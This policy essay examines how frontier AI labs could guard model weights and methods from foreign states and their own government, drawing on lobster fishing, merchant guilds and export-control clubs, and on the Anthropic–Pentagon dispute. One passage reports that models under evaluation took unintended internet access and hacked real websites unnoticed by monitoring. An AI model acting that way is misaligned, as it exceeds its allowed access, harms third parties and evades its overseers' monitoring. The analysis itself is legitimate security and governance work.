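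The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. That may be too late. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI may be one or two years from building its own successor. If those forecasts are right, labs could have the models most worth stealing before they have buildings secure enough to protect them.

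Moving to SL5 would also give the labs much the same problem that lobstermen had with trap limits. Suppose SL5 slowed a lab's research by a fifth. In a year, the lab would lose almost two and a half months to a rival that carried on as before, or about half of a five-month lead. Each lab would rather the others went first, even if all of them would accept a slowdown that applied to everyone. And if only one lab moved to SL5, a state could steal a comparable model from another.

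Three of the small island gangs agreed on trap limits fairly easily, and the islanders could see how many traps a neighbor was setting. There are also only a few leading labs, but a lab can't easily tell whether a rival has put two people in every server room.

### Ideas are harder to guard than files

An enclave protects model weights partly because they are so large. If outbound data were limited to 1 megabit a second, a thief would need six months to copy the weights out. A page of notes on a better training method would take a small fraction of a second to send at that speed, and an employee could memorize it.

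*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to this kind of know-how. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a state that stole a year's worth of new methods could get nearly three times as much out of the chips it already had.

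They found 44 ways for insights to leak, and many of them have little to do with hacking. Researchers talk about their work at conferences and over dinner, and someone may read a screen over their shoulder. The experts they consulted thought recruiting or deceiving people was highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

The main remedy is compartmentalization, or dividing the work so that few people know all of it. At the two highest levels, a lab might also have to restrict its researchers' travel and whom they may talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to hurt productivity more than guarding weights does, because it affects everyone's daily work. A lab that wants to keep its methods from a spy has to stop its own people from talking, whereas lobstermen keep strangers out by talking to each other constantly.

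A lab may have good reason to protect its weights better than its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a lab that aims for the fourth level for weights and only the second for methods. This could keep a dangerous model away from a criminal gang, which could not use a training method without a data center. But a state with plenty of chips could use the methods to build a similar model. Someone who has the weights can also learn something about how the lab made them.

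Some discoveries are dangerous in themselves, and a thief would need only an explanation of them, not the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that leading AI companies had recently made undisclosed discoveries that pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. An adversary who learned of them might be able to read large amounts of secret data, which the NSA says adversaries are already collecting for that purpose.

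### Where the labs stood in December 2026

Two days after the NSA's warning, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal's summary of the article attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the labs could spend much more on security and that the government should require them to. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both labs below SL3, while *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts them "at or just below" it.

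Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable because an outsider could easily miss a secret defense, though they could also miss a weakness. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

This dispute hardly matters for keeping out a foreign state, because SL3 aims to stop criminals and insiders. Even a lab that fully met it would be vulnerable to a capable intelligence service. According to Faisal, Anthropic calls its own security inadequate for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 in its August risk report. It treats sophisticated insiders and state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and says no other frontier developer can stop them either. This is better evidence than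 the disputed reviews, because Anthropic knows its own systems and gains little from admitting a weakness. But nobody outside the company had reviewed the risk report. According to thezvi, a trust that helps govern Anthropic could have asked for an outside review but did not.

Attackers much weaker than a state may be able to get partway into a lab's systems. In July 2026 the security startup Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts, reached the company's internal code and proposed a harmless change there as proof (Harjas, 2026, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*). The attack was part of a bug-hunting program, and the hackers used Anthropic's Claude (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). Harjas concludes that a state could easily steal the labs' secrets. The break-in supports this conclusion for code, which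 contains many of a lab's methods, but it doesn't show that Hacktron could have copied the weights.

At Anthropic, a few contractors who labeled data exploited a flaw to get an access key. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, but took no weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of it only through an outside tip in April 2026, and closed it within hours.

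Anthropic's monitoring also missed a problem with the company's own tests. According to thezvi, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after trouble at OpenAI, so it could probably overlook a careful spy too.

None of these incidents was a theft of weights, and no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. The public evidence does show that a state could probably get in.

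The weaknesses extend beyond the labs' own offices. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo) describes a 2025 report that found all the new American AI data centers open to Chinese spying. The labs have begun to hire people who know how foreign intelligence services work, and OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The head of the intelligence firm Strider said in the same outlet that states now target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries.

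### Why the harbor's methods fail against a state

A lobsterman who falls out with the others in his harbor loses their news of the lobsters and their help when his engine breaks. Labs can't punish a rival state's intelligence agency this way, because it never had their help. Anthropic, for example, can't threaten to stop selling Claude in China because it already refuses to sell it there.

The labs have more influence over friendly countries, where some organizations already use Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. If an allied government stole the weights and Anthropic found out, the company could withdraw that access, making the ally's banks and power grids harder to defend. This threat works like a harbor's because the ally would lose something it needs if it misbehaved. However, it mostly restrains friendly governments, which the labs worry about least.

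Harbor gangs can also count on finding an intruder's traps where he left them, but a state keeps stolen weights on its own guarded machines, perhaps disconnected from the internet.

Labs would also have trouble knowing whom to punish. Every lobster buoy carries its owner's colors, but an intelligence agency tries to look like somebody else. In 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude in a spying campaign, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. Members of Congress later asked Anthropic's Logan Graham why the company had taken two weeks to identify them, CyberScoop reported. Graham answered that the hackers were sophisticated and had a lot of resources. Anthropic could read the records of their activity because they were using its own service. A spy who had broken into a lab could alter its records, or might never appear in them.

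A lobsterman who blames the wrong person for cutting his traps starts a feud with a neighbor, but a lab that makes the same mistake could wrongly accuse a government of a crime, with consequences for people who have nothing to do with AI.

Unlike the harbor gangs, the labs have the law on their side, but an officer who works from another country has little reason to fear an American court. Criminal charges might keep her from traveling to the United States, but that is a minor loss compared with the gain from a successful theft. Her government could also use its own police and courts against a lab's employees or business in that country.

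Money may be the greatest difference. Alan Miller's 400 traps, worth $20,000, were a serious investment for one man at Matinicus. The largest operation in RAND's scale has a budget of up to $1 billion, or 50,000 times as much. A state can also pay its people whether or not they succeed, as the US government did when it reimbursed tuna boats for their fines. In the earlier calculation of what a thief expects to gain, a state can afford a high cost per attempt and expects almost no punishment, so labs have to rely almost entirely on security that makes success unlikely.

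### Pressures that remain

The labs can still expose what a state has done. Anthropic says in its September threat report that it disrupted each hacking operation it found, improved its safeguards and shared information with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. Once other companies know an attacker's servers, false accounts and techniques, they can block them. The next theft then becomes more expensive, because the attacker has to replace tools that it may have been using against many targets. The labs can share this information as a group without agreeing to boycott anyone.

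Exposure can't undo a theft, however, and a lab may prefer to keep quiet about one. An announcement could frighten its customers and investors, and show other thieves that its defenses are weak. Lobstermen don't have this problem, because they admit no fault when they complain about a stranger's traps.

A lab that finds a break-in can also close the route, so the state has to find another way to steal the next model. This matters more to a government that wants to keep up with the leading labs than to one that wanted the model for a particular attack.

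Any fear a foreign state has of punishment comes mainly from the victim's government. The United States can impose sanctions, expel diplomats, charge the officers involved or respond with a cyber operation. Like neighboring lobstermen, states that spy on each other will meet again and can damage each other's property, so both have reasons to keep a quarrel within limits. A lab isn't in that position with a foreign state, because it can't do the state comparable damage.

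But a government may decide not to retaliate. It may want a trade agreement more than to punish a theft from one company, or it may be unwilling to reveal how it knows who was responsible. It also has its own spies and may not want a strict rule against taking foreign companies' secrets. International law does not clearly forbid espionage, so the victim could not cite a settled rule like the 200-mile fishing limit.

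Governments also share in the defense itself. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company's background checks are enough to catch people working for a foreign state. A lab can't search an intelligence agency's files for an applicant's name, for example. They suggest that labs may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think that some measures at the two highest levels may be impossible without government help. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) go further, arguing that the US government should treat the labs' security as its own responsibility rather than as a business decision.

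How much of this the labs could do without the state is debatable. Many defenses take only money and time. A lab can build shielded rooms, require two people for sensitive work and limit how fast data can leave. If all the leading labs did so, most criminals and some intelligence services would probably fail to steal the weights. These defenses might not stop an operation with 1,000 experts and years to work, which could place an employee in a lab long before anyone knew which model would be worth stealing.

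### A company with its government's knowledge

The labs have more ways to put pressure on a foreign company, even if its government knowingly tolerates what it is doing. The company may want foreign customers, investors, chips and cloud services, and its managers may want to travel. The labs, and especially the American government, could withhold some of these things.

Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines, bribed an engineer who worked for its American supplier, AMSC, to get the software that controls the turbines. It later sold turbines with the stolen software in Massachusetts, where AMSC could find it, which an intelligence agency would not have done. A US jury convicted Sinovel in 2018, and the company agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of the more than $550 million that the court said AMSC had lost. By then AMSC had cut hundreds of jobs.

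A company that used stolen weights would also risk being recognized. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. If one of them published a lightly altered copy of Claude, Anthropic could compare the published weights with its own. The company could avoid this by keeping the model private, but it would lose the publicity and outside users that publishing brings. It could also use the stolen model to train a new one with different weights. Evidence of the theft would then be doubtful, as it already is in cases of distillation.

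What the labs can do depends partly on whether the foreign government ordered the theft or only knew about it. The American agencies that accused six Chinese companies of distillation said only that Beijing was "likely" aware. A government that only tolerates a theft may stop tolerating it if the company embarrasses it or endangers a trade deal. A government that asked for the theft, or carried it out and handed the weights to a favored company, has a reason to protect the company from the consequences. If the government carried out the theft itself, the company could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had never broken into anything, which would make a trade secret case against it harder to win.

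A state can't fully protect a company that does business abroad. China's government can lend the company money and ignore American judgments, but it can't make a German carmaker buy the model. A company that sells only at home is much safer. If it has its own chips, a protected market and no plans to publish the weights, the labs can threaten it with little more than they can the intelligence agency.

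## Can a group of labs refuse its own government?

A foreign intelligence agency that wants a model has to break into a lab or deceive someone who works there, while the lab's own government can ask for the model, offer to buy it or order the lab to supply it. Refusing is hard because the lab depends on the government to clear its staff for secret work and prosecute people who steal from it, and the government decides which foreigners the lab may serve. In June 2026, a single order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone.

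Better security could deepen this dependence. A lab may need the government's help to find foreign agents among its staff, and it would struggle to accept that help while treating the government as an intruder. Harbor gangs are also subject to a stronger authority, the state of Maine, which owns the lobster grounds but does not want to catch the lobsters itself.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

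Anthropic's refusal of a Pentagon demand in 2026 is the clearest public test so far of whether a lab can resist its own government. The dispute was about the terms on which the military could use Claude, not the delivery of its weights. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Once Anthropic had supplied the model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, the company could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Its limits on use were contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them.

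In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, the Pentagon already had the rights of access and withdrawal. The two sides were fighting over management, the right to regulate how people use the resource.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance.

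Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar its products from military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

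After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on February 27 to stop using its technology, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. In early March he issued two formal designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) points out in its appeal brief. But the two sides kept talking. On March 4 a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that they were "very close here", and in April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

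### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the one based on a procurement law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government had dropped its main argument, that Anthropic might have a back door into models it had already delivered. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. A week later Michael said Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

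The other designation used a broader law from 2018, and on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the person need not have a bad motive. When Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch, the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on models "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, while Anthropic had stated its limits openly.

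The majority said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the designation remains in force in the meantime.

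### Who took the work

Hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the military. In a memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed its safeguards as "safety theater". That is a competitor's opinion, and OpenAI may have thought the terms were good enough. Anthropic was already isolated before the deadline. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* describes it as the last of its peers not supplying a new internal military network.

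Anthropic got some support from the industry. The court docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief from OpenAI and Google employees acting in their personal capacities, and another from four technology trade associations. But no rival lab is known to have turned down work to support Anthropic, and Hegseth was right when he said he had many other vendors.

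An agreement among the labs not to replace one another would carry its own legal risk, because it would look like a group boycott of the government. Each lab could still refuse separately. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting Hegseth's terms and risking a designation, so a lab that takes the contract may only be postponing its own dispute.

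### What the government could order

The Pentagon's designations punished Anthropic but could not produce a single file. Other powers could do more.

| Power | What the government could get | How far it has been tested |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Access, or the weights if the lab agrees to deliver them | Routine for access; OpenAI delivered o3's weights to Los Alamos |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Pressure on the lab, but no access | Courts have rejected one designation and upheld another |
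| Export controls | Control over foreign users, and so pressure on the lab | Anthropic complied with the June order, which lasted less than three weeks |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for its orders, and perhaps use without the lab's limits | Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic |
| Taking property for public use | The weights, in return for payment | No known case involving weights |

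Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and fill them first, as long as the government pays. According to Business Today (2026), the act does not typically allow the government to seize a company or dictate every part of a product's design.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the law's reach depends on what the government demands. Asking Anthropic to serve the Pentagon before other customers would be close to the law's usual purpose. Asking for the same Claude without the two contractual limits would change the terms of sale but not the product. An order to retrain Claude so that it refused fewer requests would be harder to defend, because Anthropic would have to make something it does not sell. An order for the weights of a model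 that a lab has never released falls between these cases, because the lab already has the file but offers customers only the use of it.

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. In 1984 the Court held that trade secrets can be property, in which case the government has to pay for them if it takes them. Congress could therefore probably authorize the government to take a model's weights and compensate the lab. Bills now before Congress would give the government other powers over frontier models.

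The government may never need to compel a lab to hand over its weights if it writes its contracts carefully. In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI systems, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). A lab that wants a large contract might agree at the start to deliver the weights and would have little ground for refusing later.

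### How merchants restrained rulers

Medieval merchants had a similar problem when they traded abroad. The ruler of a foreign city could promise to protect them and then rob them, or let his subjects do it. In 1994 the economists Avner Greif and Paul Milgrom and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that merchant guilds solved this by threatening to withdraw all their members' trade. If they are right, private traders without an army could make a government keep its promises.

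The later book chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* models the argument as a repeated game. Each year *x* merchants bring goods to a city, and their trade is worth *f*(*x*). The city collects a share *t* in tax and spends a share *c* on protecting the merchants. It can save money by leaving some of them unprotected, but those merchants may not come back.

Trade is worth most at some number of merchants, *x*\*, where one merchant more or less makes almost no difference to the total. If the city cheats one merchant and only he stays away, it saves the cost of protecting him and loses almost nothing later. The city's promise to protect merchants therefore fails at *x*\* if each merchant enforces it alone. It also fails if a cheated merchant warns a few friends, because the city can cheat so few merchants that losing them and their friends barely reduces the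 value of trade.

A guild changes the calculation by announcing an embargo to everyone. If all the merchants leave, the city loses its whole profit from trade. In simplified notation, it keeps its promise if

*c* ≤ *g*(*t* − *c*),

where *g* is the weight the city gives to all future years together, compared with the present one.

In an illustrative city, *x* merchants bring trade worth 200*x* − *x*² marks a year, which peaks at 10,000 marks with 100 merchants. The city taxes this trade at 10 percent and spends 5 percent of its value on protection, so it earns 500 marks a year at the peak. The value of *g* is 1.5.

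| What happens | City saves now | City loses later | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cheats one merchant, who leaves | 5 marks | Less than 0.1 marks | Yes |
| It cheats 50, who leave, and the other 50 keep coming | 250 marks | 187.5 marks | Yes |
| It cheats 50, and all 100 leave | 250 marks | 750 marks | No |

The second row shows how an embargo can leak. With only 50 merchants left, each is worth more to the city, so the city has good reason to treat them well and they have good reason to stay. A ruler can therefore credibly offer special terms to anyone who ignores the embargo. A leaky embargo may still deter a ruler who gains little by cheating, but a guild that could punish its own members could make a much stronger threat.

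In 1280 the German merchants in Bruges left with most of the other foreign traders, and after two years of negotiation the city signed a new agreement. The city then respected the well-organized Italians and Spaniards but kept mistreating the Germans. The Germans' local office had no power over Germans outside the city, so it could not stop them from coming during an embargo. In 1284 several German towns cut off food to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. When Bremen's merchants refused to take part, the other towns expelled them from all the German trading offices abroad. By 1307 the Germans could embargo Bruges by themselves, and their embargo worked.

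Their alliance, the Hansa, imposed another in 1358 and threatened to permanently exclude any member who broke it. Bruges offered trade privileges to several towns. Kampen, which did not belong to the Hansa, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360. Guild members who broke ranks could also lose valuable privileges in their home towns, such as exemption from tolls.

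### The labs as a guild

The labs do have something the government will want again. An old copy of Claude gradually loses its value to the Pentagon, as the appeals court's remark about models trapped in amber suggests. The government was interested in Mythos even while it was fighting Anthropic in court, which suggests that a better model gives a lab some bargaining power. News of a dispute also spreads quickly, and Trump announced this one on social media.

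The labs would find it harder to agree on what counts as abuse. In 1261, merchants from five towns agreed to boycott dishonest wool sellers in England, and each town appointed a man to judge complaints. The labs have no such judges, and OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic lost its place there.

They also have no known penalty for a lab that takes another's contract. The others could stop sharing warnings about distillation with it, but a large military contract might well be worth more than the warnings. *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (Harbord and von der Fehr, 2011) disputes that guilds needed to punish their own members. In its version of the model, a guild only had to be able to restrict its membership. This would not help the labs much, because they can't stop a new company from training a model and selling it to the Pentagon.

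The greatest difference is where the organization is based. A Genoese merchant could stay away from a hostile city, and the officials who declared the embargo were safe in Genoa. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters in California, under the authority of the government they would be refusing. They could stop selling to it, but they would still need its permits and have to obey its courts. Export controls could stop them from moving their weights abroad.

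The government can also organize an embargo. Hegseth used the Hansa's method against a lab when he told every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic. Lin called this a secondary boycott and ruled that Hegseth had no legal authority for it. The labs would thus depend on the courts, which are part of the same state, to protect them from the rest of the government.

Medieval rulers often welcomed guilds, because merchants were readier to trade when they could punish a ruler for breaking a promise. A government that wanted early access to the labs' best models might likewise benefit if the labs could trust it to respect agreed limits, but the Pentagon evidently cared more about having no limits.

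### Who should decide

The Pentagon's case is partly about democracy. Americans elect the president, who chooses the defense secretary, and nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Lawful military uses already have to satisfy Congress and the courts, and on this view a supplier should not add its own rules.

The Pentagon also had a practical concern about relying on Claude during operations. Michael said Anthropic told officials at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. An Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which made Michael doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and it had no means of switching Claude off. But an officer can't be expected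 to know that during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The problem would get worse with several suppliers, each forbidding different uses.

Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic claimed only that it could decline to sell Claude for two purposes. Its lawyer said at the May hearing that the government could just not buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The democratic argument supports the Pentagon's right to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from another company, but it is a weaker reason for forcing a company to sell or punishing one that won't.

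"All lawful uses" also lets the Pentagon's own lawyers decide much of what is allowed, especially where the law is older than the technology. Rozenshtein argued on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that Congress should set the rules for military AI, not the Pentagon or Anthropic. This answers the democratic objection better than either side's position, because Congress is elected and its rules would bind every lab and the Pentagon. Until Congress acts, contracts may be the only place such limits are written down.

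A successful guild of labs would make the democratic objection stronger. When Anthropic refused alone, the Pentagon could buy from OpenAI, so Anthropic decided only what it would do itself. If every capable lab refused together, a few companies would decide what the country's military could use. They might also use their unity for other purposes, as the Hansa did when it set about crushing competing merchants once its members were safe abroad.

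## What formal backing would make the exclusion hold, and what would it cost?

If all the leading labs jointly refused their own government access, they would be using a power nobody elected them to hold. They would still be too weak to keep out a foreign intelligence service. A government could help with both problems by giving the labs' rules legal force, much as Maine sent wardens to guard Monhegan's waters in return for stricter fishing rules. The government would then have a large say in who gets access.

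Governments could back the labs in four ways, which differ in whom they can reach.

| Backing | Who enforces it | Against whom | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State recognition** | Regulators, police and courts at home | Careless labs, dishonest employees and thieves within the law's reach | Laws on weights are very new |
| **Export control** | The exporting country's government | People and companies that send weights abroad | The US withdrew its only rule on weights before companies had to comply |
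| **Suppliers' club** | Each member state, under its own law | Companies in member states | Two long-lived clubs, both with serious leaks |
| **Deterrence or agreement** | Rival states | Each other | None for weights |

### Giving the labs' rules legal force

A regulator can make a careless lab guard its weights better, which a competing lab can't do. Illinois will be one of the first states to try. From January 2027, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will require large developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access, as Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found security requirements of this kind in nearly all the state and foreign frameworks it examined. Their effect depends largely on how strict they are, because a lab could meet a general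 duty to protect its weights and still be unable to stop a national government from stealing them.

The government could also leave the detailed rules to private bodies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorize several such bodies to certify labs that volunteer. A certified lab would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Labs might break competition law by exchanging safety information directly, so the certifiers could also relay it.

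Protection from lawsuits helps a lab with many customers more than one that keeps its best model to itself, and the second lab may have the weights most worth stealing. Competing certifiers might also lower their standards to attract labs, though Ball includes safeguards against this.

Three major proposals on frontier AI were before Congress in December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and they differ mainly in how they would control releases.

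- The **FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July 2026 text counts unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, as a "critical safety incident". *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that this applies even if nobody has been harmed.
- The **MONITOR Act** would require the government's approval before a lab could release an advanced model. This would presumably give the regulator a say over publishing weights.
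- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the labs to test models before the labs used them even internally. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

If the revised FRONTIER Act keeps the July definition, the government would learn of the thefts that labs notice, but labs would not have to meet a federal standard for preventing them. Evaluators inside a lab could spot poor security, but each would also be another insider a spy could recruit.

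An earlier House draft, from June 2026, would help the labs cooperate. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says the draft would extend until 2035 the law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust worries. The draft would also order studies of how secure model weights are. But it would override state laws on the development of frontier models for three years, and courts might have to decide whether the override covered Illinois's duty to protect weights.

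### Export controls

An export control requires a license before anyone sends a listed item abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration put model weights on the US list for the first time. The new entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations but left out all published weights, as *The Open Weight Paradox* notes. A lab would have needed a license to send its weights to one company in India, but not to publish them worldwide.

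Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that this exception exists because nobody can contain weights once they are public. That is a good reason not to chase copies of a published model, but a weaker reason to let labs publish one in the first place.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule, so nobody knows how well the control would have worked. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the formal repeal came in late 2026. The control could have made some thieves easier to punish. A willful export violation carries up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government, the point on which the espionage case against Linwei Ding failed. But a foreign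 agency that breaks into a lab would ignore the license requirement.

Every AI service offered to the public in China has to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Developers had filed more than 700 models by the end of 2025. The review gives officials a chance to stop a dangerous service, but it is not an export control, and it has not kept Chinese developers from publishing strong models for anyone to download.

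The United States has also tried to control access to a model without listing its weights. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreigners away from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it treated the use of a hosted model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this was lawful. Export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and a customer who sends a prompt never sees the weights. Commerce could answer that customers can distill the model. But the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner object code as this kind of export, even though an expert can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it. Handing over the weights probably is a release, so the law fits the theft of a model much better than the use of a hosted one.

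Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such orders drive foreign customers to Chinese models. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone could download it anywhere. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of traffic among the top models in 2026. The order lasted only 18 days, so it can't explain most of that growth, and low prices probably explain more of it. But a foreign company that lost access to a model overnight has good reason to want one that nobody can switch off.

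The newest US rule, in effect since November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that issued the rule, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip controls by renting machines in third countries.

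Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints after developers have lost control of the weights. Chips are a plausible chokepoint because they are hard to make and can't be copied like a file. A shortage of chips would limit how many customers a company with a stolen model could serve and make it hard to train a successor, but it would barely hinder a criminal group that wanted to run one copy.

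### A club of supplier states

Export controls fail if a buyer can get the same thing from another country. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom had no founding treaty. Its members, eventually 17, agreed on lists of goods to keep from communist countries, and each enforced the lists under its own law. Any member could veto another's request for an exception.

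The best-known breach began in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. The sellers falsely described the machines as a simpler type that the rules allowed. CoCom learned of the sale in late 1985 from a letter by an employee of a trading company involved in it. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and at first believed its denial.

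A Japanese court later fined the company 2 million yen, about $15,000, for a sale worth roughly $17 million. Two managers received suspended sentences. The US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years. It is unclear how much the sale helped the Soviet navy, whose submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

CoCom depended on each member to police its own companies, and a member could be lenient with an important exporter. A similar club to restrict access to model weights would have the same weakness and less time to correct it. The Soviet buyers needed foreign engineers to install and service their machines, which gave the suppliers some continuing leverage, whereas someone who buys stolen weights needs no further help from the lab.

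The Nuclear Suppliers Group also lacks a founding treaty. Supplier countries formed it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. Unlike CoCom, the group included both superpowers from the start. They were enemies, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

Its worst failure also began with copied information. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from his job in the Netherlands. His network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and had some of the parts made in Malaysia, which was outside the group. Buyers still needed special metals and precisely made parts, which gave governments more chances to stop them. In 2003 governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

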